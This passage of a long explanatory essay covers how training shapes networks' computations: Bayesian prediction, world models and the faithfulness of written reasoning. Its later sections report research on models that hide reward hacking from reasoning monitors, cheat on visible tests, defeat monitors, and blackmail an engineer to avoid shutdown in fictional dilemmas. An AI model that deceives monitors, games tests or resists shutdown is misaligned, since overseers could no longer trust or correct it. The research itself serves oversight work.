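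Yang and colleagues then had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. Searches on the simple mathematics problems fell to 0.2% with or without the web-index tag, and accuracy rose to 92.8% with the tag and 88.8% without it. This method requires a judge that can already identify necessary searches. A grader of expected-utility decisions could similarly check the model's comparison of costs as well as its final choice, if the model writes the comparison down.

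## When training does produce the intended computation

The pump controller could learn a shortcut because the shortcut was right on every training case. The strongest objection to the argument comes from training on tasks so varied that only one function has the lowest possible loss. Researchers have trained small networks this way on prediction problems, and the networks' forecasts came very close to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. It is harder to establish whether the networks reach those forecasts by Bayesian steps.

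### Freshly drawn tasks

Suppose a training program picks a new coin for each sequence, tosses it many times and has a network predict each toss from the earlier ones. If every coin landed heads 80% of the time, the network could reach the lowest loss by always assigning heads a probability of 0.8. If instead half of the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the bias varies between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the earlier tosses.

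After h heads and t tails, the 80% coin is 4^(h − t) times as likely as the 20% coin. With 6 heads and 4 tails, the odds are 16 to 1, so the chance of another head is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the coins' biases were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right forecast would be (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which is 0.58 for the same tosses. The forecasts differ because the prior, meaning the distribution of coins, is different.

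The Bayes-optimal predictor starts from the correct prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, give an identity that shows why training favours it. Let B be the Bayes-optimal predictor, Q any other predictor and x the history so far. Under the log score,

expected loss of Q = expected loss of B + expected KL(B(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The identity holds because, for someone who knows the history but not the coin, B(·|x) is the true distribution of the next toss. The divergence is zero only when the two forecasts are the same. A network whose forecasts differ from the Bayesian ones, after any history that training can produce, therefore has a higher expected loss.

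The pump controller's training scored only its choices, so a crude rule could get a perfect score. Here the loss depends on the exact probability the model assigns after every possible history, so a crude rule increases the loss wherever its probabilities are wrong.

As with any training loss, the minimum determines only the network's outputs, and only on histories that training can produce. A real network may also fail to reach the minimum.

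### Networks that match a known posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks for which they could calculate the right probabilities exactly, then tested several kinds of network on them, including transformers, the kind behind today's language models. The main transformers had about 2.7 million weights.

In one task, every sequence uses a new secret code that pairs 20 symbols with 20 others, and reveals one pair at a time. After 15 pairs, the next symbol's partner is equally likely to be any of the remaining five. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes, so the transformer can't memorize them. Its uncertainty differed from the correct amount by an average of 0.003 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

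In another task, a process moves at random among five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Each sequence begins with a description of the process. To predict well, a reasoner has to update its beliefs about the hidden state at each step to account for the process's possible moves, then reweight them by how likely each state was to emit the observed symbol. Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 20 steps and tested them on longer ones. They also trained a version whose top two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. The table shows the average error in uncertainty, in bits.

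| Network | 20 steps (as in training) | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |

Uncertainty among five symbols is at most 2.32 bits, so the second network's forecasts at 50 steps were nearly worthless. At the training length its error was tiny, though still about 21 times the full transformer's. Both networks were trained on a new process in every sequence, but only the full transformer learned a procedure that works reasonably well past step 20. The second network therefore reached a nearly perfect loss on very varied tasks with a computation that breaks down just outside them.

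The kind of network also mattered. The loss had the same minimum for every network, but some never got near it. An LSTM, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next, did as well as the transformer on the secret codes but had an error of 0.41 bits on the hidden-state task. A network with neither attention nor memory failed at both tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues also look for signs of Bayesian elimination inside the transformers, but they say their central claim is about the function from inputs to outputs.

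### Translating between a network's states and Bayesian ones

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, an earlier DeepMind paper by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), tried to compare the steps themselves. A Bayesian coin predictor needs to remember only the counts of heads and tails, a summary that statisticians call a sufficient statistic. These counts are the predictor's state, and it has one rule for updating the state after each toss and another for turning the state into a forecast. A network with a memory also has a state and these two kinds of rule, so a researcher can ask whether the states of one translate into the states of the other.

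Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers whose average payouts it doesn't know, so it has to weigh one lever's likely payout against what it could learn by trying the other. The best policy maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, so training on these tasks directly applies a decision-theoretic criterion. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had newly drawn payouts or probabilities. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of Bayes-optimal agents.

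For the state-mapping test, the researchers trained a small separate network to translate one machine's states into the other's. They then measured how closely the translated states matched the real ones, and whether the second machine produced the first machine's outputs when started from the translated states. They ran the test in both directions.

Translation from the trained networks to the Bayesian agents worked well on both measures. In the other direction, the outputs did not always match, probably because the networks remember more than they need to. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, and so the same Bayesian state, but a network may store them differently because the loss doesn't penalize remembering the order.

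A more serious problem was that the mismatch between states was often no lower after training than before it. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that even an untrained network, with random weights, turns each history into a distinct state. The translator can then learn to extract the counts from these states, although the network never counted anything.

This weakens the more successful half of the test. If a network's states preserve the history and its forecasts are Bayesian, a good translator can connect the two regardless of what the network computes in between. The reverse direction is more demanding because a state built from the counts alone has to produce the right forecast inside the network, and the results there were mixed. The experiment is strong evidence that training produced Bayesian behaviour, and moderate evidence that the network keeps track of the counts internally as a Bayesian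 would.

### Errors that an ideal Bayesian would also make

A network that has learned Bayesian prediction keeps the prior from its training, even where that prior is wrong. Suppose the predictor trained on 80% and 20% coins is given 52 heads and 48 tails from a fair coin. The odds in favour of the 80% coin are 4⁴ = 256 to 1, so it puts the chance of another head at about 80%. More tosses won't correct this, because its prior gives fair coins zero probability. The forecast is what Bayes' rule requires with that prior, though an observer could mistake it for the result of a shortcut such as "say 80% for whichever side is ahead".

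Feder and Urbanke used errors like this as a test. They worked out from the training distribution alone how an ideal Bayesian predictor would behave under unfamiliar conditions, then checked whether trained transformers did the same. In one of their training families, each token stands for a pair of values with eight possibilities each. The two values change randomly and independently of each other, by rules that are new in every sequence.

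To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers shuffled the 64 labels and kept the new assignment fixed throughout a sequence. Neither predictor had information about the shuffle. Suppose, as a small example, that the first value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the second is always 0, and the labels for (1, 0) and (1, 1) are swapped. The tokens now read (0, 0) or (1, 1), each half the time. A predictor that assumes the two values are independent gives all four pairs a probability of 1/4 and has a loss of 2 bits per token, while one that accounted for the swap would have a loss of 1 bit. More data can't remove the extra bit of loss, because the first predictor always treats the values as independent.

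The table compares the extra loss per token, relative to a predictor that knows the true rules, in the two settings they tested.

| Setting | Predicted long-run limit | Ideal predictor after 1,024 tokens | Transformer after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less predictable sequences | 0.966 | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| More predictable sequences | 2.237 | 2.299 | 2.309 |

In a second test, the rules changed after 256 tokens. The ideal predictor assumes fixed rules, so it keeps counting the early tokens as evidence. Similarly, a coin predictor with an even prior would forecast about a 50% chance of heads after 256 tosses of a coin with a 20% chance of heads and 256 tosses of one with an 80% chance. When the rules for one of the two values changed, the extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 0.173 bits. This implies 0.345 bits when both change, and the transformer's figure was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke point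 out that any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the match mainly confirms that the transformer kept them separate. The better evidence is that its loss stayed close to the ideal predictor's before the change, during the jump and throughout the recovery.

Two more tests used sequences from the training families. One measured predictions after a token's first appearance in a sequence, when the predictor has not yet seen what follows it. If all tokens in the family tend to be followed by the same common ones, the rest of the sequence still provides a clue, and the transformers used it about as well as the ideal predictor, to within 0.015 bits. Transformers trained on a family without this tendency made almost uniform forecasts, as they should. The other test examined when predictions improve by expecting a token's earlier successor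 to follow it again. For one type of sequence, the ideal predictor gained 0.262 bits from this at the 64th token and the transformer gained 0.263.

Given these results, a poor score off-distribution doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a shortcut, because an ideal learner with the same training might have done equally badly. For instance, the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA was much worse calibrated on other question sets, but a perfect Bayesian that had seen only HotpotQA might have been too. To tell the difference, a researcher has to work out what the ideal learner would have done. The pump controller's shortcut can't be explained this way. The controller receives the probability and both costs, so once its task is to minimize expected cost, the right choice follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on a prior.

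The transformers did not always reach the ideal, even though the loss had a unique minimum. In a harder family with 16 labels, the assignment of labels to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor had an extra loss of 0.038 bits, and a simpler Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs had 0.124. Two-layer transformers had 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, close to the simpler predictor. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040.

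These results cover only networks with at most 26 million weights and artificial sequences. Feder and Urbanke also warn that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". Their tests examine only outputs, though they are much harder for a shortcut to pass than an ordinary test, because the shortcut would have to reproduce the ideal predictor's mistakes as well as its successes.

### How varied the tasks need to be

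Wider training can reduce the errors from a wrong prior. The coin predictor with an even prior would put the fair coin's chance of heads at 53/102, or 52%, after the same 52 heads and 48 tails. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a much more general result of this kind. An insurer, for example, might have last year's accident counts for n drivers and want to estimate each driver's underlying accident rate. The best estimate depends on how rates vary among drivers, which the insurer doesn't know.

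Cannella and colleagues show that training an estimator on many randomly generated populations of drivers can prepare it for this. If it reaches the Bayes-optimal solution for that training, its average squared error on any real population will be close to that of an estimator built using the true distribution of rates. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The estimator can adapt because the n counts contain information about the population they came from.

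The guarantee covers every distribution of rates within a known range, but it assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random independent events. If accidents came in clusters, the estimator's prior, though broad, could still exclude the true distribution of the counts, as with the predictor with shuffled labels.

Real training sets contain a finite number of tasks. Suppose a program has only three coins, with biases of 31%, 47% and 82%. The network with the lowest training loss stores those three biases and infers which coin it has. A network that treats every bias as possible has a slightly higher training loss but does better with a fourth coin. Allan Raventós and colleagues studied this with linear regression in a 2023 paper on task diversity and "non-Bayesian" learning. According to Feder and Urbanke's summary, the diversity of the training tasks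 determined whether a network behaved as if it were choosing among a finite set of tasks or as if it had a continuous prior. In the second case, the network uses the more general method because it has not reached the exact minimum of its training loss.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a test case where the intended computation is well known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

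They then tested the model on new tasks. If it had organized its predictions around Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a little further training to learn other quantities that depend on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They trained it on many small data sets of such quantities and examined its predictions for cases outside them. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

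The model was also trained to predict the force of gravity, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. For one sample of solar systems it found cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. For a comparison model that received the true physical state, the search found Newton's law every time.

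The transformer had a new solar system in every sequence, so its training met the main condition for a unique minimum. But the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse. A network can predict an ellipse by fitting a curve to past positions, as Kepler did, or by calculating gravity. Both methods give the same positions and the same loss. They differ only when someone retrains the network for another purpose, as happened with the two pump controllers whose costs changed.

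The force experiment may be a somewhat unfair test of the transformer. A planet's mass appears in the formula but hardly affects the planet's own orbit, so the orbit reveals little about it, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. That objection doesn't apply to the board game Othello, where the moves so far determine the whole board. When Vafa and colleagues had an Othello model reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had pieces wrong but still implied the correct set of legal next moves, so the model had kept the information about the board that its training task needed most.

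Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate, initially unrelated symbol for each, so the network had to learn which positions were near each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and added some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how well a linear formula could calculate various quantities from its activations. The table gives the best fit they found, where 1 is perfect.

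| Past positions visible | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly but enough for Newton's method. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, a short time Δt apart, the next one is roughly 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)², where a is the acceleration due to gravity at r₂. The network only has to work out this acceleration.

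The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for low loss would therefore have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian network by restricting what it could see, and they chose the restriction because they already knew that two positions are enough. (A fit of this kind shows that the activations contain a quantity, not that the network uses it.)

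### What broad competence implies

Two theorems from Google DeepMind show what an agent must have learned if it does well on a wide range of tasks.

The first is in Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The fruit grower's decision can illustrate the method. Suppose a controller makes the best choice on ordinary nights and whenever someone announces a change in conditions. An inspector knows that covering the trees costs $200 and that frost would destroy $1,000 worth of blossom, but doesn't know the chance of frost, p. The inspector announces that a heater will prevent frost with probability q and will otherwise do nothing. The chance of frost is now (1 − q)p, and the controller should stop covering the trees when this falls below 20%. If it stops at q = 1/3, the inspector can infer that 2/3 × p = 0.2, so p = 0.3.

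Announcing changes to other conditions, such as the temperature at dusk, reveals which of those conditions influence frost. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of this type, the best choices under every such mixture of changes determine the causal relations and the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome's value. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is slightly wrong, and for small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret.

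The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the conditions that determine its payoff, just as covering trees doesn't affect the weather. It also assumes that the inspector knows the agent's utility function, that the best choice depends on the conditions, and that the agent adapts to each change once that change is specified. A controller that covers the trees whenever dusk is colder than 4°C would ignore the heater, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

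The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment stays the same while the goals vary. To find out how often an action leads to a certain result, the inspector offers a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. The result must occur either at most r times in 100 attempts at the action or more than r times, and the agent must commit to one of these. If the true probability is 0.3, a capable agent will choose "more than r" when r is small and switch to "at most r" when r reaches about 30, so the inspector can estimate the probability from the switching point.

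The agent need not be perfect. Suppose its chance of achieving any goal with up to n successive steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the model's error is 0.068 when n is 101 and 0.022 when n is 1,001. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. But for a rare result with P = 0.001, the limit at n = 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A competent agent may therefore know very little about rare events.

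The proof requires a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, with fixed probabilities and every state reachable from every other. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average. But they also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent whose goals all concern the next step, because that agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

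These results go further than Savage's representation theorem, whose probabilities need not reflect the real world. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities, so an agent that meets their conditions must have acquired that information somehow.

The theorems establish much less about how the agent decides. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table listing the best action for every goal and history would pass the same test, since an inspector could put the same questions to it. Both theorems also assume that the agent has low regret on all the goals or changes the inspector will try, including any that were not in its training. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this.

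The theorems also don't favour one decision theory over another. In the first, the agent's decision doesn't influence the conditions that matter, and in the second, the probabilities stay fixed whatever policy the agent follows. Neither setting includes a predictor that responds to the agent's policy, so an agent could satisfy either theorem and take either one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

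## Training on and reading a model's written reasoning

Dewey preferred to train systems on how to reason, which is a more direct remedy than varying the training tasks. Language models make this practical because they can write out their steps before they answer. A grader can score those steps, and a reader can check them for shortcuts. Both uses depend on whether the model actually uses the written steps to produce its answer.

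### Scoring the steps

Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer is right. Process supervision also trains it on the steps, either by having it imitate good solutions or by scoring each step it writes. Under outcome supervision, a model can get full marks for a correct answer it reached through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens.

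The experiments used school word problems and a language model with 70 billion weights. For process supervision, the model learned to reproduce solutions that people had written. For outcome supervision, it was given five worked examples, wrote its own solutions to the training problems, and learned from those that ended in the right answer. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct answers. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the right answer, 12.

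In the tests, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers either took the most common answer or had a second model, called a reward model, choose the best solution.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
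| Process | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Two models with nearly the same score on answers could thus differ a good deal in how often their written reasoning was sound. The figures for faulty steps are rough because raters often disagreed. Counting only faults that both raters saw would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting faults that either rater saw would raise it to 31.7%.

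The reward model trained on answers had learned only to predict whether a solution would end correctly. Its predictions matched human ratings of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the outcome-supervised model further, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the reward model's training used no step labels. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. The pump controller's training was different, because the wrong rule always led to the right answer.

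The models that wrote better steps did not transfer better either. On algebra problems from another collection, all the models got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

Newer models still write faulty steps, though apparently less often when they reason at length. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports human-confirmed illogical shortcuts on 13 of 69 questions for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 5 of 114 when the same model used extended reasoning, and on 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. When asked in a separate session to check its solutions to the 69 questions, Claude flagged an illogical step in all 13 faulty ones, but also in 40 of the other 56. Random flagging at the 40-in-56 rate would catch all 13 about 1% of the time, so the model could probably tell good steps from bad to some extent. The paper takes the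 13 correct flags as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but spotting an error on rereading doesn't show that the model had noticed it while writing.

### The steps are outputs too

Process supervision scores a model's written reasoning steps as well as its final answer. This rules out some computations, but the argument about shortcuts still applies to the rest.

Suppose a language model replaces the pump controller and trains on the same three cost pairs, with a grader who checks both its written comparison and its choice. The model could learn to write out both expected costs correctly but make its choice separately, by avoiding the more costly error. The text and the choice always agree on the training pairs, so it gets full marks for both. At costs (2, 3) and a leak probability of 0.3, it will write that shutting down has an expected cost of 1.4 and holding 0.9,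 and then shut the pump down. A reader can see from the text that something is wrong, which wouldn't be possible if the controller wrote nothing.

The fault can be harder to see if the model also has to estimate the probability from evidence. A model that has already settled on shutting down could write 0.45 instead of 0.3. The expected costs are then 1.1 for shutting down and 1.35 for holding, so the arithmetic is correct and supports the choice.

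*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning, or it can go straight to the answer, because the prompt is still part of the model's input when it answers. If the answer comes from the direct route, the written reasoning may be plausible and may even correlate with the answer without having produced it.

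A researcher could test whether a model's decision depends on its written reasoning by changing the written probability from 0.3 to 0.5, updating the two expected costs to 1.0 and 1.5, and letting the model continue. If the model switches from holding to shutting down, it used the text, and if it still holds, it did not take its decision from the text. Even a switch would not show how the model arrived at 0.3. The test would suit Yamin and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which wrote out expected costs before choosing.

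### Planted hints

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers have no independent record of what led to the answer, so they test faithfulness by adding a known influence. They might add the hint "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure" to a multiple-choice question. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses similar wording. If the model chooses B with the hint but another option without it, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

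The best-known test of this kind, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025), examined reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write at length before answering. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often did not mention the hint that had influenced their answers, disclosing it as little as 25% of the time.

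Young gave 12 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint. Some hints cited a professor's opinion, for example, and others offered information the model should not have had. The models chose the wrong option the hint pointed to in 10,506 cases. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

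| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In an extreme example, GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in its reasoning in 93% of 819 cases but never in its answers. Overall, someone who reads only the answers would miss most of these influences, while the reasoning contains at least a trace of nearly nine in ten.

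A trace is weak evidence, however, because the search words included "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can turn up in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Some models would also have picked the wrong option without the hint, in which case there was no influence to report. Young cites a companion study in which the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, so comparing rates from different studies isn't safe.

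A stricter test covers newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) told 15 open-weight models about a user's leanings and then asked for an opinion, for instance on a county's vote about resettling refugees. They counted the reasoning as disclosure only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, so mentioning the user's politics was not enough. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's email. In each case, the model received either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which it had to infer the preference.

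All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Part of that difference may be due to coincidence rather than concealment. Every preference appeared in two opposite versions, so a model that ignored the user's preference when taking a side would match it half the time. Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had been uncommitted without the cue, which helps. But if models take less notice of what arrives through a tool, some of the silent matches are coincidences.

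### When the text has to carry the work

A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way, which is the main argument for reading its written reasoning. Hint tests mostly measure a model's propensity to reason in writing, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from its need to do so.

In a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed in the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. A network with 60 layers can therefore run only about 60 layer-sized operations in succession before it writes something, however long the prompt is. Each written token lets it start again at the bottom layer with an earlier result, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

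Comparing two expected costs takes two multiplications and a comparison, which a large network might well do within its layers, so this argument gives little assurance about the pump problem. It applies better to a plan with several hundred stages, where the value of each choice depends on the value of the next and the model has to work backwards from the end. Unless the model finds a quicker method, it must write down intermediate results. Small models may reach this limit sooner. Yamin and colleagues' stronger models made far fewer contradictory choices when a prompt asked them to reason in writing, so the writing evidently affected their choices.

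Korbak and colleagues caution that although the text must contain some of the reasoning, it may leave out the part a reader cares about. A model could also use words in senses that people can't decode, but current models mostly keep to ordinary language because they learned from human writing.

Later measurements fit the argument reasonably well. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that current models are typically monitorable on tasks where they need written reasoning, though this may not last. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks, according to thezvi's review *Gemini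 4 Argon*. This is the expected result if hard tasks require written reasoning.

Training affects how much a model includes in its written reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for reasoning more briefly, which developers do to reduce computing costs. Another model rated how completely and clearly the reasoning led to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 training steps.

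They then tried to reverse such losses by rewarding text that makes the answer more predictable. For each question the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the reward for a piece of reasoning is

ln P(answer | question, its own reasoning) − ln (average of P(answer | question, reasoning) over all the pieces).

Suppose a model writes four analyses of a pump decision, two in favour of holding and two in favour of shutting down. If the model follows its analysis, "hold" might have a probability of 0.9 after the first two and 0.1 after the other two. The average is 0.5, so an analysis that led to "hold" gets a reward of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the model ignores its analysis, "hold" is equally probable after all four and the reward is zero.

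This recovered 56% of the lost rating on the science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It passed the visible tests without solving the problem and kept the cheating out of its reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions before the new training and 37.4% after it. The training also reduced cheating from 86.3% of tasks to 26.6%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of solutions to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less.

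The reward strengthens the link between text and answer, which the edited pump calculation would test. It does little to ensure that the text derives the answer. An analysis consisting only of "so hold" could earn the same 0.59 as a full comparison of expected costs. If all four analyses correctly favoured holding, the reward would be zero even for a model that followed them exactly.

### Penalties on written reasoning

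Penalizing a model for bad reasoning can train it to reason better, or to stop writing the bad reasoning down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally saw one of these effects when a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) was also applied to a model's written reasoning.

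Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, including Argon. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

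If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model discussed fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone tracking the vocabulary would have taken its 61% drop for a great improvement, although the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, though it rests on two runs. Google's stated policy, which thezvi quotes, is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

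Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's written reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This happened when training included a common penalty for drifting away from the original model's outputs, which isn't specific to hacking. The likely explanation is that the original model usually wrote about solving problems, so keeping that text and changing only the solution brought a smaller penalty than changing both.

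Process supervision can still be useful. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it might lead models to reason in safer ways, and it produced sounder steps in the word-problem experiment, though that experiment did not measure whether the steps were faithful. For expected-utility training, the danger arises when the shortcut and the criterion lead to the same choice. If a grader deducts marks whenever the model writes "a missed leak costs more, so shut the pump down", the model can avoid the deduction by weighing the probability, or by leaving the sentence out and choosing as before. When the shortcut and the criterion agree, both responses earn the same score.

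### Teaching reasons

Process supervision grades a model's reasoning about the task at hand. A model can also learn from explanations of why some choices are better than others, set in situations quite unlike those it will face. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after an earlier study found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

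They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and averaged its misbehaviour over three such tests.

| Training examples | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
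| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the second and third rows, the assistant always declines to misbehave, so the difference in results came from the rest of what it wrote. The researchers got the fuller responses by adding instructions about ethics and transparency when they generated the examples, then removing those instructions before training.

The advice examples are less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas that resemble the test, and the resulting model also had the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on the lookalike dilemmas lowered the test score without improving results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included lookalike dilemmas, almost never blackmailed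 anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

Models can also learn reasons from documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories gave the characters' reasons and were not about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

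This is good evidence that what a model reads and writes about reasons affects how far its behaviour generalizes. It also fits the argument about shortcuts. A model that refuses to blackmail could be following the rule "refuse when the email mentions an affair", but an explanation that appeals to privacy and honest dealing is harder to reconcile with such a narrow rule. But including some explanation in the examples was not enough. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match the constitution more closely, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Yamin and colleagues' templated calculations also carried over poorly to some unfamiliar framings.

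Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the training works. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives the user, and they had turned off its extended reasoning in these examples. The model may have learned principles that it applies when it chooses, or it may have learned what sort of character Claude is and predict what that character would do. Some of their results suggest the character explanation. Even before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI had a name other than Claude, although a principle about sabotage should apply whatever the AI is called. After training on the constitution documents, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

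## Testing the computation inside the network

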